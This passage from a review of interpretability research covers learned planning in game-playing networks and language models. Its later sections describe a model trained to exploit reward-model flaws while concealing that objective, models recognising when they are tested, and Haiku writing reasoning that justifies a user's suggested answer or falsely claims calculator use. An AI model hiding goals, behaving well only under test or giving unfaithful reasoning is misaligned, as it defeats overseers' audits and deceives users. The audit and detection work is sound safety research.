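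The team's own earlier work raises an objection. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that this network doesn't do that, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan. The later results weaken this conclusion, since two routes can clearly exist side by side until one suppresses the other, which is arguably search on the definition used here. But the strength of a route depends on which one connects first, how straight it is and whether it goes down or right. This is evaluation only in a loose sense, because the network could settle on a route this way without comparing the routes' predicted outcomes.

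It's also unclear to what extent the network has a goal separate from its planning method. A path ends at a particular target, and editing the path changes where the box goes, so the path channels represent a goal in a modest sense. However, the network's general tendency to move boxes onto targets is built into the kernels that start paths at targets. Researchers have found no activity they could change to give the network a different goal, such as lining the boxes up along the wall.

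The claim seems fair if a mesa-optimiser only needs to construct plans for a fixed purpose and select among them. But the work doesn't show that researchers can find an unknown goal, because they already knew what this network had learned to do.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. From a single position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move. Even without search, its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600. It has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares much as a language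 model treats a word.

Many good chess moves need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its decision, although nothing has happened on that square yet.

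To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied Leela's activity for a single square from the altered position into its processing of the original. They measured the effect as the fall in the correct move's log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

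In a middle layer, copying the activity for the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the square the researchers had altered and the one where the first move ends, copying the activity for the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

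Leela also has an attention head that often carries information from the square where the third move ends back to the square where the first move ends. Cutting only that connection, out of the head's 4,096 connections between squares, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting all the others together. A probe predicted where the third move would end with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% is partly due to the selection of puzzles, which all had a single best line that Leela had found.

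Leela therefore passes the decoding and intervention tests, at least in positions of this kind, but not the mechanism test. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

### Several lines, and how far ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer sequences. Signals about the fifth move were often clear, but those about the seventh were weak. The results also varied a lot with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles.

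Cruz also looked at positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the activity for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that its choice depends on the later consequences of both moves. But Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

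Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, came closer to finding a mechanism in a newer version of Leela. They used transcoders, which are auxiliary models that replace a layer of the network with sparse features that are easier to label, and they used a similar method for the attention heads. In their main example, White could checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a quieter capture higher. One feature marked the squares that an enemy rook defended. When the researchers activated it on the pawn's square, as if the rook protected the pawn, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%. Removing a different feature, which marked one of White's pawns near the king, raised the probability to 90.6%. They infer that the network was giving too much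 weight to defence.

This explains much about one position, but it isn't yet a general algorithm like the one for Sokoban. Lin and colleagues also found that the features behind the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7%. They describe this as parallel reasoning, but some separation is expected because Leela calculates each move's score from the squares where it starts and ends. Separate pathways also don't show that the network compares the moves' consequences.

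Two features that Lin and colleagues labelled show the contrast between perception and planning on a small scale. One, labelled "opponent's knight", was active on every such knight and nowhere else. The other, for squares from which the opponent's queen threatened checkmate, matched its label 67% of the time it was active and responded to only 10% of such threats. The second label may be too broad, since the network could divide these threats among several narrower features. *Chessformer* (2026) reports many readable features in another chess network, including some for forks, where one piece attacks two others. But a fork is already on the board, so a feature for it doesn't show that the network has considered what happens next.

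### When the network finds the move and plays another

A network can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, developed a way to read which move Leela would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer before the last layers replaced it with another.

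They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, and similar criteria gave 23,601 that Leela solved, so the problem isn't rare. Both groups showed signs of look-ahead. For example, probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy in the puzzles that Leela got wrong, compared with 90% in those it got right. In the puzzles it got wrong, the correct move was usually a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quieter move instead.

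Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but not in these puzzles. When they changed the activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that caution is part of the cause. But in a broader set of puzzles, the same change also led Leela to solve 34.4% of those for which no layer had found the answer, so the change does more than uncover moves the network had already worked out.

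This is a serious problem for the prediction test, because a researcher who had traced only the look-ahead would have predicted the winning move in all 8,648 puzzles and been wrong each time. Researchers know which channels in the Sokoban network turn a path into the next action, but nobody has described the circuit in Leela's last layers that overrides the move found by look-ahead.

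## Language models: planning a word ahead and reasoning in text

A language model is the same type of network as the chess program Leela, but it outputs tokens instead of chess moves. For most tokens, it hardly matters what comes ten words later, but rhyme is an exception. A poet who improvises the second line of a couplet will often find that no rhyming word makes sense at the end, so it's safer to choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Researchers therefore know to look for a plan around the end of the couplet's first line, and they know roughly what it should contain.

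Finding the plan is still harder in a language model than in a network that plays Sokoban, where each square of the board has its own activations. A language model can produce more than a hundred thousand different tokens and has no separate unit for each.

### Linking features into a graph

A transformer's two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Neurons in the MLPs are usually polysemantic, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced them with a transcoder, the kind of sparse imitation that Lin and colleagues used for Leela. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features.

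To explain one output on one prompt, they build a graph in four steps:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token.
2. They add the activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can label. The transcoder and the error nodes together give exactly the model's output on this prompt.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning how much each position draws on every other. The input to a feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features.
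4. They draw an arrow for each contribution, remove the weak ones and group features with similar meanings by hand.

If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, the arrow between them has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the total input to $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and weight 0.5, a "say a capital" feature has activity 3 and weight 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.3. A "say Austin" feature then receives 2 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 3.5, mostly from the two labeled features. Tracing the arrows back from "Texas" leads to "Dallas".

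The graph describes the imitation, so researchers still have to test its arrows on the real model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suppressed Haiku's "Texas" features and activated its "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the state as an intermediate step.

### What the graph leaves out

The method's most serious omission is how attention patterns form, since it holds them fixed. For example, Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Haiku copied the "B" from the second option, but it doesn't show why Haiku used that option instead of the others, which is the main thing to explain.

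Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap. The score that determines how much one position draws on another depends on the activity at both, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, M_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of a feature at the position receiving information, $b_j$ is the activity of a feature at the position supplying it, and $M_{ij}$ depends on the attention head's weights. In the multiple-choice example, "correct answer" features on "1945" raised the score, especially when other features indicated that the model had to pick an option. Moving the "correct answer" features to a different option changed the model's answer. But the attention a position gets also depends on the scores of other positions, and researchers still have to search by hand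 for features that direct attention away from a position.

The graph also omits features whose suppression matters, and it covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. A researcher who found a "say during" feature on one prompt could therefore easily overestimate how generally the model uses it.

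Another worry for planning is that the transcoder may shorten chains of reasoning, because its features can contribute to every later layer and so skip steps. In one graph about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested such a transcoder on a small logical network built with known workings, and found that it could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the network's behaviour but misrepresented its computation.

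Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes. Their results are therefore best read as evidence that a mechanism exists in at least some cases.

### Choosing "rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the subject combining only at the last word.

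The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. When Haiku wrote "like", the "rabbit" features were activating features for comparisons, which suit a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to fit "habit" instead. When the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated one for "green", the edit affected the last word only if they made it at the line break.

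To test this more widely, the researchers activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The second line ended in the chosen word in 70% of cases. Many of the poems had nothing to do with either word, so this would rarely have happened by chance. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku originally wrote about a peaceful night. It wrote about a meadow when "green" was activated, and about the moonlit path of a lone white rabbit when "rabbit" was.

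Some of the other lines fit their endings less well. A poem about a bot called Claude ended by saying that it tried to be "helpful and green", where the last word sounds forced and the line doesn't seem to lead up to it. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have improvised the rest, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

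Haiku represents two candidates at once, like the two routes in the Sokoban network, and this is arguably search by the definition used here. It is less clear how Haiku selects one.

Newer Claude models also seem to choose rhymes early. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a different technique, for finding the pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given word later. The pattern for the rhyme word was present at the start of the line, and swapping it for another word's pattern changed the whole line.

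### "An accountant"

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so independent researchers can't repeat the rhyming experiments on Haiku. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen used similar graphs to study Qwen-3, a family of Alibaba models that anyone can download. By their definition, given earlier, a model is planning if its representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

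In their simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The article must be "an" if the noun is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper", so the model needs some representation of the noun before it writes the article. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for financial records activate features for "accountant", which activate features for saying "an".

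Of the 458 nouns in the test, 353 take "a", so a model that always writes "a" is right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore scored the two articles separately. They also used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to work out how many dogs remain before it can choose between "is" and "are".

| Parameters | Writes "an" when correct | Writes "is" when correct |
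|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | rarely |
| 4 billion | sometimes | slightly under half the time |
| 8 billion | more often | always |
| 14 billion | over 80% of the time | always |

The smaller models could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the result to choose the verb that comes before it. They produced the right number whichever verb they had written, which led to phrases like "there are 1 dog".

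To test whether the noun features cause the model's choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero where the model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a".

The two articles might differ because a plan changes the model's output most when it favours the word the model would otherwise be unlikely to write. Suppose that without a plan "a" leads "an" by 3 in log odds, so the model writes "a" 95% of the time. If the "accountant" features add 5 in favour of "an", its probability rises from 5% to 88%, and removing them drops it back to 5%. If the "therapist" features add 5 in favour of "a", they only raise its probability from 95% to nearly 100%.

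The "accountant" features act largely through the features for saying "an", rather than favouring "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would need no planning, but this doesn't fit well with the similar mechanism they found for "is 1 dog".

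The ability is inconsistent even in the 14-billion-parameter model. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", none of the models wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases where it was correct. They had few features for the upcoming noun, and changing those features had little effect.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen then tried to reproduce the rhyming result. They had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 write 985 first lines on 43 topics and the smaller models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

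Its circuit looked different from Haiku's. In most couplets, the model began the second line with little sign of a plan. As that line neared its end, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to draw on features at the end of the first line, which represented the sound to match. For a first line ending in "stayed", one feature represented the vowel and another the final "d". The model copied these forward and used them to pick "laid".

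The sound features control the rhyme. Suppressing them and activating those from another couplet made the larger models produce that couplet's rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning. The 40% rate is respectable, since these models rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention.

The evidence for backward planning was much weaker. The edit changed the middle of the line as well as the last word, so the researchers tested whether the new middle led to the new rhyme better than the old one did. They removed the last word from both versions and had the model finish each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often with both, so the new middle didn't clearly help lead to it.

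On a few couplets, the models did have features closer to the "rabbit" features, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases that fitted the feature's word, and larger models did so more often. The result depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated the feature. It suggests that the models plan at most one phrase at a time.

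Training may explain why models plan so little. A language model first learns by predicting each token of an existing text from the real tokens before it. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still sees the correct "an" when it predicts the next word, so it can still predict the noun. Failing to plan causes only one wrong prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

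### Twenty-three models that seem to plan

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma (Google) and Llama (Meta) families.

Their method needs no transcoder. They collected first lines ending in ten different rhymes and averaged the model's activity at the end of the lines for each rhyme. To steer from one rhyme to another, they added

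$$\mathbf{v} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}})$$

to the activity at a single token, where each $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average for one rhyme. Most of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply a new last word. For example, Gemma 2 had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the earlier words lead towards the rhyme, the model should supply words like "trick" more often than chance, even without "brick". All the models did this, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led to the old one.

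The results were similar for questions. Steering from "whale" towards "elephant" at the end of a question made all 23 models produce the article "an" more often, before they reached the noun.

However, steering towards a specific word was much less effective than steering towards a sound. In an experiment with "night" and "light", word steering changed a word's probability by at most 20% in one Gemma model and 50% in a larger one. These models mostly seem to plan for a type of ending, whereas Haiku's features stood for particular words.

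### Where the rhyme is stored, and where it matters

Steering at the last word of the first line has the same ambiguity as editing the cheese channels in the maze agent. A model that has just read "fright" must represent its sound to read the line. Replacing that activity may just give the model a different first line to rhyme with, rather than change a plan.

The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved any rhyme information found there from elsewhere. Nicole Ma and Nick Rui therefore compared the two positions in 14 models in *Where's the Plan?*. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and in the largest model of each family they did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line.

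To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one position, across all layers, from the "fear" line into the model's processing of the "fright" line, and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
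|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. In the other large models, the rhyme could be decoded there, but changing it had almost no effect, so the decoding and intervention tests gave different results.

Ma and Rui also traced how Gemma-3-27B moves the information. Around layer 30 of 62, copying activity at the last word stopped producing the new rhyme, and copying it at the line break started to. Five attention heads carried most of the signal between the two positions. Changing only what these heads copied from the last word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. Changing random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used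 only five pairs of lines, so these percentages are rough, but the contrast with the other models is large.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. Haiku and Gemma-3-27B use the line break, and Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B does too. Ma and Rui's Llama model doesn't, although it is nearly eight times as large as Gemma-2-9B. Size alone can't explain the difference, and nobody yet knows what does.

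The studies also define a plan differently. A model could prepare for the rhyme by looking back at "fright" as it writes each word, without storing anything at the line break. Ma and Rui's negative results show that most models don't move the rhyme to the line break before starting the line, which doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so even their result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't test backward planning.

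The two tests of backward planning differ as well. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads to its rhyme better than chance, and a suitable phrase just before the last word could be enough to pass. In Gemma-2-9B, the attention heads that carried the rhyme mostly affected word choice near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test, asking whether the edited line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. Their steering could have hidden a small advantage of the edited line, since it pushed the model towards the new rhyme whatever the preceding words were.

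The interventions also differ in what they change. Hanna and Ameisen altered only the features that met their selection rule, and the rule missed many. Maar and colleagues steered with an average difference in activity, which includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. The difference between "elephant" questions and "whale" questions might contain a signal for "an" itself, in which case steering would change the article without going through the noun. This could help explain why Maar and colleagues found planning of articles in very small models, while Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never wrote "an". The prompts may also matter, since Maar and colleagues began theirs with an example of each article.

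The results fit together fairly well if most open models prepare for the next word or phrase and only a few carry a rhyme from the start of the line. Haiku's planned rhyme "rabbit" remains the most detailed example of one word shaping a whole line.

### Reasoning written out as text

Language models can also plan in the text they write. They often solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Each step becomes part of the input for every later token, which gives the model more computation before it has to answer, just as the Sokoban agent gained computation by walking in circles.

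Reasoning in text also lets researchers inspect and change an intermediate result as easily as the prompt, without finding a feature or training a probe. Suppose a model solving a puzzle writes "so each box holds 4" and goes on to answer 12 in 90 of 100 runs. A researcher can change the 4 to a 3, let the model continue 100 times and count the answers again. If the model now answers 12 in only 20 runs, the sentence clearly affects the answer. If it still answers 12 in 90 runs, the answer probably comes from somewhere else.

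But a plausible step needn't describe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Haiku:

- To find the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote that the square root of 64 is 8. The graph showed it using the 64 to get the 8, so the text matched the computation.
- To find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation.
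- In a third problem, it had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by the coming 5.

The last case is hard to catch by reading Haiku's steps, because the true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians) and 0.8 looks like a reasonable approximation. The researchers exposed the problem by varying the user's suggested answer, and Haiku's steps consistently led to whatever the user had suggested. When they added suggestions to the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes wavered but always reached the right answer.

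Working backward from the 4 is also backward planning, because the representation of the answer shapes the text that leads to it, over a longer distance than from "accountant" to "an". Maar and colleagues connect this to earlier studies in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote reasoning that justified it. Newer models trained specifically to reason also write such justifications, which are the product of a hidden plan.

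The graphs don't show why Haiku used the suggestion, because that depends on its attention patterns, which the method held fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find, so the examples can't show how often written reasoning misleads.

A model's explanation of its own method can be wrong even if its answer is right. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku gave an answer that described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its circuit had instead used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5, and the two results combined to give 95. Haiku had learned to add and to explain addition from different aspects of its training, so its explanation did not have to match its method.

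### Changing course in the middle of an answer

Deliberation also involves noticing a mistake and correcting it. Lindsey and colleagues traced an example in an ordinary answer. A user asked Haiku to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, but after one sentence it wrote "However" and refused.

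In the graph, "However" traced back to two groups of features, one for harmful requests and one for the start of a new sentence. Haiku had represented the danger before the sentence ended, but grammar and consistency kept it writing until the full stop. The researchers confirmed that sentence breaks matter by asking it to write without punctuation, which made it more likely to keep complying.

When Haiku spelled out the word, its activity represented a bomb and a request for instructions, but hadn't yet combined them into a request for bomb-making instructions. Activating a feature for that combination at this point could make Haiku refuse immediately. Someone reading only the answer would see a sudden "However" but couldn't tell whether Haiku had just recognised the request or had recognised it earlier and kept answering.

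Attention was again important. When the researchers held attention patterns fixed, suppressing the new-sentence features made Haiku refuse directly, without the "However", but when they let the patterns change, Haiku continued to comply. The graph included features that mattered but not the main way they worked.

### Steps that never reach the page

A model can work through intermediate steps without writing them down. Anthropic asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active partway through Claude's processing, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, Claude worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Its internal activity contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although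 neither number appeared in the sentence.

These word patterns seem to matter especially for reasoning. When Anthropic removed the most active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero, and it wrote worse rhyming poetry than a much smaller model.

Written reasoning therefore gives researchers access to only some of a model's intermediate steps. They can read and edit the steps the model writes down, but the internal activity behind each token still determines what it writes next. The word patterns expose part of that activity but reveal little about the circuits that produce it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also notes that the basic technique finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can pick out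 "rabbit" or "spider", but a plan that takes a sentence to describe might appear only as scattered words, or not at all.

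## Hidden objectives in language models

Some goals take a whole sentence to describe. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever the system that grades its answers would score highly, and to hide this objective. They then had other researchers look for the objective without knowing what it was. Because Marks and colleagues had chosen the objective, they could tell who had found it, which is rarely possible with a goal that a network learns on its own.

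A reward model is a network that learns from human ratings to score answers. Developers use its scores to train language models by reinforcement learning, so a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, for example, the language model may learn to pad its answers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the training worked. It had two stages and used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

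1. The model learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The other five preferences help distinguish a general objective from a collection of habits. A model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on preferences it had only read about. Marks and colleagues found that their model acted on preferences that had never been rewarded in training, so what it learned from the documents must have influenced its behaviour.

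### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each method helped, especially since the teams combined them.

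Later experiments used a language model as the auditor, which let researchers add or remove one tool at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, such an auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed if the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents.

This suggests that the autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. An auditor might notice that the model adds chocolate to an omelette, find a sparse feature active at that point, and look up the training texts that activate the feature most. If one of those texts describes the fictional study, the auditor can read the explanation there.

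An ordinary search can find the same texts faster. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let auditors search only the data from the first stage, the auditors often entered a term like "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the second stage and mostly looked there. A developer investigating a real model can't count on finding a document that states its objective.

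### A topic or a goal?

Lindsey and colleagues, whose graphs revealed the planned rhyme "rabbit", also studied this model. They found features for reward-model biases just before the middle of the network, often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

A feature in that position could represent a goal or only a topic. Training may just have linked the assistant's role with reward models, so that the topic comes up whenever the model is about to answer. Suppressing a goal representation should weaken all 52 preferences together, including the five that training never rewarded, while leaving the model able to explain what a reward-model bias is. Suppressing a topic representation might impair that explanation without stopping the model from adding chocolate to an omelette recipe.

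The order in which topics appear across the model's layers is weak evidence that it has a goal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activity into text (by a method described below), descriptions from the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned particular preferences instead. This would fit a model that starts from what reward models score highly and then works out what that means for the present question. But the order alone doesn't show that the earlier activity produces the later activity.

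An audit can succeed without identifying a goal representation. In the experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an auditor succeeds by establishing that the model knows its odd behaviours exploit documented errors in reward models. That knowledge may not cause the behaviours, just as a person can know that he interrupts people without that knowledge making him interrupt. The five unrewarded preferences are better evidence that the model's knowledge drives its behaviour, though they don't show which features are responsible.

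### Features for being tested

Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only in tests will pass them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests but was much better than earlier models at recognising them.

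Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on prompts saying it was being tested with its activity on prompts saying it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activity while it took the misalignment tests, much as Maar and colleagues steered models from one rhyme to another. According to Nanda, the model then seemed not to recognise the tests, and the researchers could go back to measuring how it behaved.

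A model's recognition that it is being tested is closer to perception than to a goal. The conversation so far largely determines it, and a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ in little except whether they look like a test, much as Hubel and Wiesel could rotate a bar of light. Writing a pair of prompts that changes only the model's goal is much harder.

Sparse autoencoders can also find features for test recognition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) explains that the company's researchers usually start from a worrying transcript, look for important features in it, and then use those features as probes on other transcripts. The drawback is that even a short transcript can contain thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice.

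To reduce this, Anthropic's researchers trained an autoencoder on the average activity over a whole turn of the conversation. In one example, a model answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88). The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest one from the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the averaged features identified a particular turn from a set of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features, probably because averaging loses information about specific words.

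### Activation oracles

Instead of labelling features, researchers can train a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this with a copy of the model under study. They insert the activity into the copy's processing of a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", which contains a placeholder for each list of activity values. At placeholder $i$, they change the copy's own activity $\mathbf{h}_i$ to

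$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the activity under study and the double bars give the length of a vector. The fraction keeps only the direction of $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the factor in front makes it as long as the activity already there. The same oracle can therefore accept activity from different layers, or the difference between two models' activity.

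The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some, it had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received before a conversation. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the ones whose activity it received. None of the activity came from models with planted secrets, which appeared only in the tests:

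| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Best earlier method using internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| A word that a model gives hints for but never says | 21% | 4% |
| A coded instruction that a model follows but never reveals | 59% | 52% |

Questioning the models directly also worked fairly well. The best method that didn't use the models' internal activity was to have a model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

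Karvonen and colleagues also tested models they had trained to give bad advice on a narrow subject, such as risky investments. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activity before and after this training. An auditor using the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject of the training. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model itself. Most of the models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible, but the test shows only that the oracle could help find a topic.

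Oracles often give wrong answers, and because they weren't trained to express doubt, a wrong answer can look the same as a right one. It is also hard to tell how much they read from the model's activity beyond the text of the conversation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the activity and answers from that. For example, if a model is playing a pirate, the oracle might reconstruct the words "Ahoy, matey" and correctly answer that the assistant is a pirate, but anyone could learn this by reading the conversation.

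Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with 100 invented people. They trained models on facts about each person, such as a favourite food, then recorded the models' activity on a sentence that contained only the person's name, so reconstructing the sentence wouldn't reveal the food. The oracles for three open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. So oracles can read some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes several improvements, including using activity from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task.

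### Natural language autoencoders

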